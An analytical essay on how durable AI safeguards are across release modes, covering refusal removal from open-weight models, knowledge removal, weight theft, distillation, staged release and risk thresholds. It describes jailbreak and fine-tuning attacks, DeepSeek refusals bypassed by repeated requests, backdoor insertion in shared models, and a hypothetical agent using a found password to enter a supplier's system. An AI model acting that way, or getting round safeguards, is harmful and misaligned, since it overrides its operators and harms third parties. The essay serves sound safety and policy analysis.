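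Ten thousand users is a large number for one altered model, but not an absurd one. The toolmaker's figures average about 3,700 downloads per model, and the most popular models presumably have many more. Sharing hardly matters now to someone who could remove the refusals in ten minutes. It would matter a great deal if removal became expensive, because a defence would then have to deter everyone able to pay for removal and willing to share the result.

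Running a large model is expensive, even for an attacker who uses altered weights that someone else paid for and shared. The hardware for Llama 3.1 405B costs $200,000 or more. The attacker would need the same hardware to run the original model privately, so this expense alone doesn't show that the refusals protect against misuse.

The reply is stronger when hosting companies refuse to run altered copies. Someone who uses an intact model through a host pays only for what they use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task on a set of nine evaluations. If no host will serve a copy without refusals, an attacker who wants one has to buy or rent hardware and set the model up. Refusals and hosts' rules therefore protect more together than either would alone, because an attacker could use a cheap hosted model if the intact version didn't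 refuse or if a host agreed to run an altered copy.

This works only for models too large to run on ordinary computers, and only where hosts can recognise altered copies. Casper and colleagues describe methods that might help hosts do this by inferring from the weights alone which model another descends from. A company that rents out bare machines may never learn what its customers run on them. The creator of the removal tool is also preparing for platforms to take down altered models, and told NPR he wants his tool to remain available if they do.

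Casper and colleagues warn that when many people modify and redistribute a model, any of them can insert a backdoor. A criminal who downloads an altered model to write malware can't easily check whether the model will also put a flaw in the malware. This risk may deter careful attackers from using shared copies, but those attackers are also the most able to remove the refusals themselves.

### What the altered model still knows

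Removing a model's refusals would matter little if the model had no dangerous knowledge to provide. Dombrowski and colleagues measured knowledge and compliance separately. They tested knowledge with multiple-choice questions that are mostly harmless in themselves, and counted whichever of A, B, C and D the model gave the highest probability as its answer. This gave them an answer even when the model would otherwise have refused. They tested compliance with 1,111 open-ended questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. A model can score well on the first test and refuse nearly everything in the second, which means it still has the knowledge despite its refusals.

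The FT's altered Llama 3.3 also answered a question about the toxicity of ricin that the original had refused. The article doesn't establish that the altered model's answers were accurate, and a confident wrong answer could hinder an attacker. But the gap that Dombrowski and colleagues measured widens with model size, so the possibility of errors is less reassuring as models improve.

A developer can do more about this premise than about the other three, through knowledge removal. In the invented figures used earlier, trained refusals miss 0.9 of attempts under open weights. Their load is 0.10 if they are the only working safeguard and 0.03 if knowledge removal stops most of the attempts that get past them. Knowledge removal therefore reduces how much protection depends on refusals for any one technical subject.

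The two safeguards complement each other mainly because values, as long as nobody has removed them, can cover harms that require no rare knowledge, such as threats and romance scams. Values could also help when a user supplies missing knowledge in the prompt, since a model might refuse to work through papers on making a virus more dangerous. Casper and colleagues note that no tamper-resistant safeguard yet addresses knowledge supplied this way.

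Removing dangerous knowledge may also make a model's values harder to apply. Kawin Ethayarajh, who researches AI at the University of Chicago, told the FT that removing such material could leave models "naive" and unable to detect malicious purposes. A model that has never learned why a piece of equipment matters for weapons may treat a question about buying it as ordinary shopping. Developers who filter training data should test whether the model still responds to other signs of bad intent, such as a user asking how to keep a purchase secret from the authorities.

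### People who leave the safeguards in place

The sceptical argument is convincing about determined attackers, but most people who run an open-weight model probably never alter it or look for an altered copy. A few of them will ask for something harmful in anger or despair. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism consortium, told NPR that some altered models cheerfully praise a user's idea of making a bomb. He worried that such encouragement might push isolated people further. An unaltered model that calmly declines could make a difference to them, even though they could find a better way to get the same information with a short search.

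Honest developers are a second group, since ordinary fine-tuning can erode refusals by accident. Dombrowski and colleagues add that such a developer may then publish the weakened model or offer it through an API, where malicious users can find it. Some evidence suggests that defences can help here. After harmless fine-tuning, a Llama model defended with CRL, which builds on circuit breaking, had an average harmfulness score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended version. Both versions averaged 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning, so testing only malicious attacks would miss CRL's benefit.

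Delay can also be valuable. If a safeguard held for three months after release, software companies could use those months to fix flaws the model might help attackers find. AISI similarly argues that the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to act before today's best cyber capabilities become available with weaker safeguards. But a safeguard that lasts 90 minutes, as Gemma 4's reportedly did, gives defenders no useful time.

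Any delay would also shrink as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of an attack fell fourfold each year, a rate chosen only for illustration, a safeguard that costs $100,000 to remove today would cost about $1,600 to remove three years from now. The cost of removal is also capped by the cost of training an equally capable model from scratch, which is falling too.

Agents may be the best reason to care about the values trained into open-weight models. Suppose a small company runs an open-weight model overnight to tidy its servers, and the agent finds a password that would let it finish faster by entering a supplier's system. No provider or employee is monitoring it. Removing specialist knowledge from the model won't help, because using a password doesn't require any. The company could set up its own monitoring, but many small companies won't. Whether the agent uses the password may then depend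 entirely on its trained values.

The company wants the agent to stop, so it has no motive to remove those values. The values need to survive only the company's own fine-tuning and whatever the agent reads while it works, including text that someone has planted to mislead it. This is much easier than resisting an attacker who controls the weights, and developers could make progress on it even if the sceptics are right about attackers.

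### The missing evidence on broader values

Most of the evidence so far concerns refusals of requests, which are a narrow part of what a developer might mean by values. Values would also affect how an agent treats people outside the conversation, whether it deceives its user, and what it does when nobody has asked for anything harmful. A model could lose its refusals and keep some of these other dispositions, or the reverse.

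There is very little direct evidence about how durable broader values are. Hossain and colleagues measured only how models respond to harmful requests, and state that they studied defences based on refusal. The model with safety built into its pretraining, in *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, comes closer to testing broader values, but the outcome measured was again the rate of harmful responses. No result described here shows whether an altered model that writes malware on request would also deceive its own user.

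The little indirect evidence available isn't encouraging. GPT-4o gave hostile answers on unrelated subjects after Betley and colleagues trained it on insecure code, which suggests that narrow training can shift broad dispositions. The cheerful bomb advice that Hunter described is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's values survive when its refusals are removed, since a model that still had those values would presumably show some reluctance. But Hunter observed only a few models informally, and nobody had trained them specifically to keep broader values under tampering.

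Developers could test this more directly by removing a model's refusals, giving it agent tasks that offer a harmful shortcut nobody has requested, and comparing its choices with those of the intact model. A second comparison, after ordinary fine-tuning on business data, would be more relevant to honest users. Until somebody publishes such results, claims that a model's values are durable should be treated as unproven.

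### GLM-5.2 and refusals that were missing from the start

Fragile refusals can still protect someone who leaves them in place, but only if the developer trained the model to refuse. SaferAI, a nonprofit, compared Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. According to The Next Web, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Claude refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it.

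CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The difference in refusals was therefore far larger than the difference in capability. But Claude is a hosted model, so its provider's access-level safeguards may have contributed to the difference in refusals, and the comparison doesn't show how much of it came from the weights.

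GLM-5.2's lack of trained refusals saves a skilled attacker perhaps ten minutes, but it mainly affects everyone else. The model won't refuse a teenager who asks on impulse how to break into a school's network, and a company that runs it as an agent can't count on it to stop at a dangerous step. Trained refusals could have helped in both cases, even though they would have been easy to remove.

Some defenders see an advantage in this. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked its servers, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital can't. Refusals in an open-weight model wouldn't have blocked defenders for long, since defenders can remove them as quickly as attackers can. Z.ai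 could have trained the model to refuse without hindering specialists much, except those who needed help in the middle of an emergency.

The successor, GLM-5.3, is stronger. Z.ai trained it specifically to find software vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, so independent replication would be valuable.

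Refusals in an open-weight model as capable as GLM-5.3 prevent very little deliberate misuse as long as attackers can download GLM-5.3 instead. They still protect the model's ordinary users, who didn't choose it to get help with crime.

### Loads under open weights

The table separates people who set out to cause harm from everyone else, including impulsive users, honest developers and companies that run agents. It assumes attackers have no equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

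| Safeguard | Load against deliberate misuse | Load for everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge removal | Highest for technical subjects, close to zero for harms that need no rare facts | Third |
| Trained refusals, with hosts that reject altered copies | Second, but low | Highest for harmful requests |
| Broader durable values | Unknown, probably low | Highest for agents, if the values survive ordinary fine-tuning |
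| Classifiers published with the model | None, if the attacker runs the model privately | Second, where whoever runs the model installs them |
| The developer's own monitoring, account checks and data moderation | None | None |

Knowledge removal ranks first against attackers by a wide margin, although the experiments behind that ranking used fairly small models. Refusals rank high for everyone else on the assumption that most people keep the refusals in place. Nobody has counted how many people do, and the rise from 600 altered models to more than 8,000 suggests that their share may be falling.

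Refusals would rank higher in the column for deliberate misuse if a defence withstood the full range of attacks without weakening the model's abilities. None of the defences that Hossain and colleagues tested came close to doing this.

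## When a model passes from one release mode to another

A developer chooses safeguards for one release mode, but the model may not stay in it. Thieves can copy a hosted model's weights, a competitor can train an open-weight model on its answers, and the developer may later publish the weights. A developer can therefore estimate a safeguard's value by adding up how much protection it provides in each mode, weighted by how likely the model is to enter that mode and how long it will stay there.

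### Theft and leaks

When someone copies the weights of a hosted model, the classifiers, monitoring, account checks and fine-tuning data moderation stay behind on the provider's servers. Trained refusals, durable values and knowledge removal travel with the copy. For a hosted model, these weight-level safeguards act as insurance, and the value of that insurance is

*I* = *p* × Δ*H*

where *p* is the chance that the weights get out during the model's useful life and Δ*H* is the harm the safeguard would then avert.

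In the invented chat service used earlier, refusals miss 20% of harmful attempts, classifiers miss 5% and account checks miss 50%. This example adds knowledge removal, which misses 30%, and assumes that harm would total 1,000 units if every attempt succeeded. It also assumes that after a leak, attackers make just as many attempts, but the classifiers and account checks are gone and the refusals miss 90%. The last column assumes a 5% chance that the weights leak at launch.

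| Safeguard | Harm averted while hosted | Harm averted after a leak | Expected harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | 28.5 | 0 | 27.1 |
| Knowledge removal | 3.5 | 630 | 34.8 |
| Trained refusals | 6 | 30 | 7.2 |

Knowledge removal averts the least harm while the model is hosted, but the most expected harm once the developer factors in the chance of a leak. About nine-tenths of its value here comes from the harm it would avert if the model leaked. If the chance of a leak were below about 4%, the classifiers would avert the most expected harm.

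The example describes a public leak, in which everyone gets the weights. A thief who kept them secret might make far fewer attempts. With a tenth as many attempts, the expected value of knowledge removal would fall from 34.8 to 6.5. A group able to break into a well-defended AI company could probably also teach the model the missing knowledge, and refusals would hardly slow the group down. Weight-level safeguards therefore protect better against public leaks than against espionage.

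The best-known leak happened in early 2023. Meta had offered the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. Meta's screening of applicants immediately stopped limiting who could get the models, and the models had no refusal training that the leaked copies could have kept.

Developers can also reduce *p* through better security. Tse and colleagues list cybersecurity protection among the requirements of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models with systemic risk, including models under open licences. Security matters even for a developer that plans to publish its model, because a theft during testing would release the model before the checks were finished. But a developer can't work out *p* from a security commitment, so it should test its choice of safeguards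 against a range of values.

### Distillation

Distillation can transfer a hosted model's abilities to a competitor's model without anyone copying the weights. The provider's access-level safeguards work while the competitor collects answers to train on, although fake accounts can get around some of them. They have no effect on the competitor's finished model, which will have the original model's refusals and values only to the extent that it learned them from those answers.

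Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, provides some evidence on what transfers between release modes. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training the model on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* compares this allegation with joint tests by AISI and CAISI.

K3 is about as good as Fable 5 at general programming. Z.ai's model card *GLM-5.3* gives K3 88.3 and Fable 5 88.0 on Terminal Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. K3 did much worse on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 flaws in the engine that Chrome uses to run web code. It scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2% with their system-level safeguards disabled. K3 never gained full control of a target, but the US models did in 20 of the 41 tasks.

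The Decoder suggests that Anthropic's classifiers may explain the difference. They block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of it. If that's right, classifiers on a hosted model also limit what attackers can later get from other companies' open-weight models, a benefit that an ordinary removal test would miss.

This remains a hypothesis. Another plausible explanation is that K3 had less practice on cyber tasks during training. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and raised its ExploitBench score from 24.4 to 54.4 through later training alone, which included such practice. A competitor that can't copy exploit-writing skill from a hosted model may still be able to train its own model to write exploits.

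K3's safeguards didn't block exploit development or offensive operations in the AISI and CAISI tests. If Moonshot did train on Claude's answers, K3 gained much of Claude's programming ability but not its refusals on hacking. A distiller would probably discard refusals because they are useless as examples of good code. Broader dispositions such as caution might transfer more easily because they can be part of useful answers, for example as a warning before a command that deletes files. The tests didn't measure these dispositions, and other stages of Moonshot's training could have changed them.

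Capability therefore seems to transfer more readily than refusals, but we can't tell from the K3 case whether broader values transfer too. A cleaner experiment would start with two models that have similar skills but different values, train a separate copy of a third model on each one's answers, and then compare the copies.

Developers also distil from open-weight models, where no provider can limit the number of answers they collect. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, a US company, used data from Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 and other open models in the final training phase of its own open-weight model, Inkling. Knowledge removal offers limited protection against distillation from either kind of model. A model can't pass on a procedure it lacks, but the new model may have learned it from its own pretraining data.

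### Open weights on other companies' servers

GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion parameters, so most users will need a company to host it. That company can add the classifiers, monitoring and identity checks that the published file lacks. Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and monitoring to shift from developers to distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models. The safeguards built into the weights also remain, unless the host serves an altered copy.

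But users can choose their host. Suppose nine out of ten hosts run a classifier that misses 5% of harmful requests, and the tenth runs none. The average miss rate across the hosts is 14.5%. An attacker who compares them will choose the tenth, where the miss rate is 100%. The average better describes the miss rate for people who ask for something harmful on impulse, using whichever service they already have.

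Low prices make it easier to move between hosts. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long attempt to attack a simulated company network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At the developers' advertised prices, the same use would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused shorter hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. A host that monitors repeated refusals could catch such attempts, but a banned attacker could start again on another host at little cost.

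A host that keeps no records can't investigate misuse, but it may have legitimate customers. *How far behind are open models?* notes that people who test models on private questions may use such hosts to keep the questions from leaking.

Developers can try to influence hosts through the licence. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that GLM-5.3's licence requires Z.ai to review the security of certain hosting companies with revenue above a threshold. This may improve the services most people use, but it exempts smaller hosts, where attackers are more likely to find weak safeguards. Z.ai also published a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That licence places almost no conditions on use.

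### When customers can download what they trained

Some fine-tuning APIs let customers download the trained weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* rates a fine-tuning service as less risky than open weights because the provider keeps control of the model. The company's own service, Tinker, gives customers a lot of freedom, including over the training data and the formula that training minimises.

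Once a customer downloads a fine-tuned model, the provider no longer controls how it is used. The provider can screen the training data and test the model before handing it over, but afterward it can't run output classifiers, monitor use or withdraw access. The model keeps whatever refusals and durable values remain after the customer's training. In the earlier hypothetical example of a fine-tuning API, attackers succeeded in 0.9% of attempts. Without the classifiers and account checks, they would succeed in 36%, or 40 times as many.

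How much risk the download adds depends on whether the original model's weights are already public. Inkling's are, so a customer whose data Tinker rejected could train the model on rented hardware instead, and the download mainly saves them some effort. If the original model were closed, a complete customised copy would give the customer nearly everything a thief would want.

A provider of a closed model can avoid this by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and letting customers download only that. In the usual method, low-rank adaptation, the new weights in one part of the network are

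*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

*W* is the original grid of weights, and *B* and *A* are two much narrower grids that training adjusts. If *W* has 8,192 rows and columns, it holds about 67 million numbers. With a width of 16, *B* and *A* together hold about 262,000, or 0.4% as many. The adapter is useless without *W*, which stays on the provider's servers when customers fine-tune through an API. With an open-weight model, everyone has *W*, so people can easily share a modification that removes refusals as a small adapter file.

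Honest customers could lose protection without noticing. Suppose the company with the study assistant for high-school students moves its customised model to its own servers to save money. Fine-tuning may already have weakened the model's refusals, and the company would now also lose the provider's classifiers, which had compensated for this. The provider could reduce the risk by reporting how the model performed in safety tests without those classifiers, and by supplying a classifier that the company can run itself.

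### GLM-5.3 and staged release

In a staged release, the developer chooses when a model changes mode. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed publishing the weights for two weeks because the model's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected. It first gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and finally published the weights. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and have announced no end date for this requirement.

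Identity checks matter most while access is limited to partners, and classifiers and monitoring matter more once the API opens widely. When the weights are published, only the safeguards built into them are sure to be included in the file.

Each stage can produce different evidence. Thinking Machines proposes giving defenders early access so they can find and patch weaknesses, and letting vetted defenders fine-tune the model to build defensive tools. Safety researchers with access to the weights can study how the model's safeguards fail. During monitored public access, the developer can then see how people try to misuse the model. Casper and colleagues think the main advantage of staging is that developers can change the safeguards, or the release plan, before the weights are public.

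Misuse seen through an API is only a limited guide to misuse of open weights, though. API users know that the provider may be watching, and an attacker who expects the weights in two weeks can wait. The traffic also shows the model with its refusals intact, so developers need to test an altered version as well. Thinking Machines fine-tuned copies of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and ran its weapons and hacking tests on them. The copies provided no help beyond what existing open-weight models offered. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts of a system whenever the release mode changes, even if the model has not.

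Two weeks is also very little time to repair software. Z.ai claims to have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, according to IlSoftware.it. Developers have to fix each real flaw and users have to install the fix, and the flaw can be exploited in between. *Open-weight models*, a collection of studies by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users.

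The last stage, releasing open weights, differs because the developer can't reverse it. The *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in a month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. Deleting the page would not delete any of the copies.

A developer that holds back a model's weights can still publish them later, so waiting makes sense when a short delay is likely to produce useful evidence. The drawback is that researchers and defenders who need the weights must also wait.

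### How much time hosted safeguards buy

Even if a hosted model never changes release mode, its capabilities will probably appear in somebody else's open-weight model. Researchers express the lag as the age of the closed model that the best open-weight model matches. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The gap on that index was eight points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

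| Estimate | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |

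The lag differs even between hacking tests. On AISI's short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, but on long simulated attacks it only matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the longer figure as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice what public benchmarks show. If that applies to Epoch AI's index, the general lag would be closer to eight months than four.

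These figures also give only the age of the closed model that an open-weight model has matched, so they don't show how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jump in hacking ability it observed in two closed models in April 2026. Anthropic argued in July that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the leading US models but can't make them equal. Anthropic isn't neutral on this, because it competes with those developers and wants stronger action against distillation.

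Access-level safeguards on a given capability provide most of their protection before an open-weight model gains the same capability, after which attackers can switch to that model. If the safeguards avert *h* units of harm a month and the open-weight model lags by *ℓ* months, they avert about *hℓ* units in total. For example, if *h* were 10, they would avert 40 units over a four-month lag and 70 over a seven-month lag. After the lag, the safeguards would still limit misuse of any newer capabilities that the provider had released in the meantime.

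The period may be longer for attackers with little money. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics processors caught up with leading models within a year. Someone who avoids hosting services and can't rent powerful hardware may therefore have to wait months longer than a well-funded group.

A few months of safeguards can prevent more harm afterwards than during those months, because defenders can use the time to find and fix flaws. Suppose the safeguards avert 40 units of harm over four months, and the fixes made in that time reduce later harm from 10 units a month to 6 for the next two years. The fixes then avert 96 units, more than twice what the safeguards averted directly. This benefit depends on defenders having access to the capable model during those months, and on their fixes reaching users before attackers have a comparable model.

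The same four months may help defenders much less in biology. A company can sometimes patch software within days, but Anthropic expects defence against engineered viruses to take years even in the best case, and cites the US programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines as an example. Open-weight models may also lag by more or less in biology than in hacking, and AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results. A developer that relies on hosted safeguards to give defenders time would need to know how soon open-weight models will catch up in that subject and how long the defence will take to build.

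## What release mode implies for the decision to release

If classifiers, monitoring and account checks keep most attackers away from a dangerous ability, a developer may reasonably offer the model through an API. Publishing the same model's weights may still be unacceptable. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A developer can judge a hosted model as users receive it, safeguards included, but has to judge open weights by what a capable attacker could get out of them.
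2. Nothing replaces the safeguards that stay on the developer's servers.
3. Nobody can reverse the release.

### How far the threshold drops

Suppose attackers make *N* attempts, each attempt succeeds with probability *R*, and each success causes damage *D*. A developer that accepts expected harm of at most *T* can release the model only if *N* × *R* × *D* ≤ *T*. The most damage per success it can accept is therefore

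*D*ₘₐₓ = *T* / (*N* × *R*)

In the invented example used earlier, an attempt succeeded with probability 0.005 under chat-only access and 0.9 under open weights without knowledge removal. For the same number of attempts, the acceptable damage is 180 times lower under open weights. Knowledge removal cut the open-weight probability to 0.27, which makes the acceptable damage 54 times lower than under chat-only access. The second premise is too strong as it stands, because knowledge removal can make up for part of the lost protection on technical subjects.

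The third premise matters because tests can miss dangerous abilities. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has an undetected ability that would cause 10 units of harm a month. If a provider notices after two months and withdraws the model, the expected harm is at most 1 unit. If the weights are public and the ability stays useful to attackers for three years, the expected harm is 18 units. But if another developer would have published an equally capable model after seven months, the first release adds only 3.5 units. Irreversibility therefore adds the most expected harm when a model is much more capable than any other model attackers can download.

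### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

The framework by Tse and colleagues is a joint project of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. Tse and colleagues accept the argument that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted model.

The framework's thresholds depend on four dimensions. The deployment environment covers where people run the model and who oversees it. The threat source is whoever or whatever could cause harm, from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to groups with resources like the developer's. Enabling capability is what the model can do without safeguards, including anything a well-resourced group could bring out by fine-tuning. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. The first three determine exposure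 to risk, and the fourth determines how much exposure is tolerable. A model might therefore be too dangerous to publish now but acceptable later, for instance once DNA suppliers screen orders more thoroughly.

Developers then place the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after someone removes the refusals or trains the model for harm | Publish the weights |
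| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures | Restrict or stage access, for example through an API or for vetted researchers |
| Red | Unacceptable in at least one area, such as biological threats | Suspend or postpone release |

For hosted models, the measures that make a yellow-zone risk tolerable include identity checks, restrictions on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of deployment. Tse and colleagues state that all three depend on control the developer loses by publishing the weights. So every alternative they list for the yellow zone limits who can get the weights, or at least delays publication.

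A model therefore has to be in the green zone before anyone may download it. If a staged release ends with publishing the weights, the developer needs evidence by the last stage that the model is in that zone, such as new test results or repairs to the software it could attack. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3's staged release as good practice, but they don't explain what would have put that model in the green zone after two weeks.

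A point in the framework's favour is that a company which publishes its own weights accepts stricter thresholds for them. But the framework gives no numerical thresholds, so two developers could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model. It also recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, which made sense when the best closed models were fairly harmless. Once the frontier includes models that can break into well-defended networks, a model well below it can still be dangerous.

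### How OpenAI tested the worst case

Developers of open-weight models had often estimated harm by reporting how frequently the published version refused unsafe prompts, but an attacker can remove the model's tendency to refuse. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers instead fine-tuned the model as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this method malicious fine-tuning.

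The tests in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examined whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry, or in cybersecurity. They also examined whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, towards creating a known biological threat.

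The team assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, and gave them tools such as a web browser. OpenAI did not release these versions.

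OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a hosted model it had already judged to be below High. In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat a version of o3 without refusals by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and did worse on the other three. On tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, the two scored about the same on average. In hacking, no version of gpt-oss outperformed o3, and the extra training made little difference. Every model, including o3, failed all the simulated network attacks unless the testers gave it hints.

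Repeated attempts could make up for some of this weakness. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker who uses a private computer to search public source code for flaws might accept that many tries, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

For the second question, the team compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest in biology, but on most tests at least one other open model scored at or near the level of the unaltered version. The team did not fine-tune the other models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already get from them and overestimated what gpt-oss would add.

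The estimate of absolute danger could also be too low. Wallace and colleagues had fairly little training data, used simple tools and did not try to put back the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out. A patient attacker might have got more from the model.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training. That was a sound basis for publishing it, because losing hosted safeguards matters much less if a model is acceptable with its refusals gone and its dangerous skills deliberately improved. Wallace and colleagues called their results noisy and left the final decision to OpenAI's wider review.

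### What has changed since gpt-oss

The baselines are now badly out of date. No model in the study could complete a simulated network attack unaided, but GPT-6 Astra has since done so in AISI's tests, and the open-weight GLM-5.3 can write working exploits for Firefox. Showing that a new model is no better than o3 would still be reassuring, but few leading models could meet that standard. It is now much easier to show that a model is no better than the best open-weight model, but this is much less reassuring because open-weight models have become more capable.

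In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel had objected to this moving target and criticised OpenAI for relying on its own framework without external oversight. The second criticism is slightly too harsh, since SecureBio helped run some of the tests and other outsiders gave feedback, but OpenAI still made the decision itself. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks and presented no comparable evaluations.

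That seems to have been typical. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, checking for four evaluation practices suited to the risks of open weights. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none. The threshold argument requires developers to know what an attacker could extract, but most of them evidently haven't tried hard to find out.

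### When an equal model is already public

The best argument for publishing a model that fails an absolute risk test is that publishing it adds little marginal risk. If attackers can already download an equally capable model with equally weak safeguards, withholding a second one protects almost nobody and keeps it from legitimate users.

Models with equal test scores can still pose different risks. Wallace and colleagues note that models may differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune, and in how often they make things up. A model with GLM-5.3's hacking ability that could run on a laptop would add a lot of risk, because attackers would no longer need to rent hardware or find a host that tolerates misuse.

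Small increases can also accumulate, as in the "boiling frog" scenario described earlier. Suppose each of ten releases raises an attacker's chance of success by 0.02 over the best earlier open model, and every developer allows an increase of up to 0.03. All ten models pass, and together they raise the chance by 0.20. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. Developers could do this by setting a second limit, measured from a fixed starting point. If they also refused to go more than 0.10 above the level before the first release, they would release the fifth model but not the sixth.

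A fixed limit works only if other developers follow it. If one developer publishes the sixth model anyway, the others add little safety by holding back an equivalent. The marginal argument is therefore fairly convincing for a single developer but poor as a policy for the whole industry, where each developer's baseline results from the others' releases.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 there were reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman of OpenAI did not support a ban. The industry's main response was Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), it had 235 corporate signatories by early August, including Nvidia and Amazon. OpenAI signed later than the others, and Anthropic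 published its own response three days after the letter.

The signatories oppose prohibiting open weights, though they concede that developers can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI that attackers use. They add that open weights let many researchers look for flaws, and that depending on a few closed models creates single points of failure and hides misuse from outsiders.

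In the reply, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and says the company has never advocated a ban. But he thinks open weights may carry more risk of misuse than closed models, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them after release. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He also thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not help, since those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

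Both sides have money at stake, because many signatories sell chips, hosting or products built on open models, and Anthropic sells access to models it hosts. Both sides' premises need checking regardless of their motives.

Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the July attack, which supports the letter's point about defenders' access. Verified access to a hosted model could have served the same purpose, but only for an organisation that already had approval, and many defenders outside the US can't count on getting approval. Gomes adds that only 30 countries have public cloud regions with the specialised chips that advanced AI needs, and that other countries can run smaller open models themselves.

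None of this shows that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The answer probably differs by subject, since defenders can fix software much faster than they can protect a population against a new virus. The letter's argument about defenders mainly concerns cybersecurity, and developers shouldn't extend it to biology without separate evidence.

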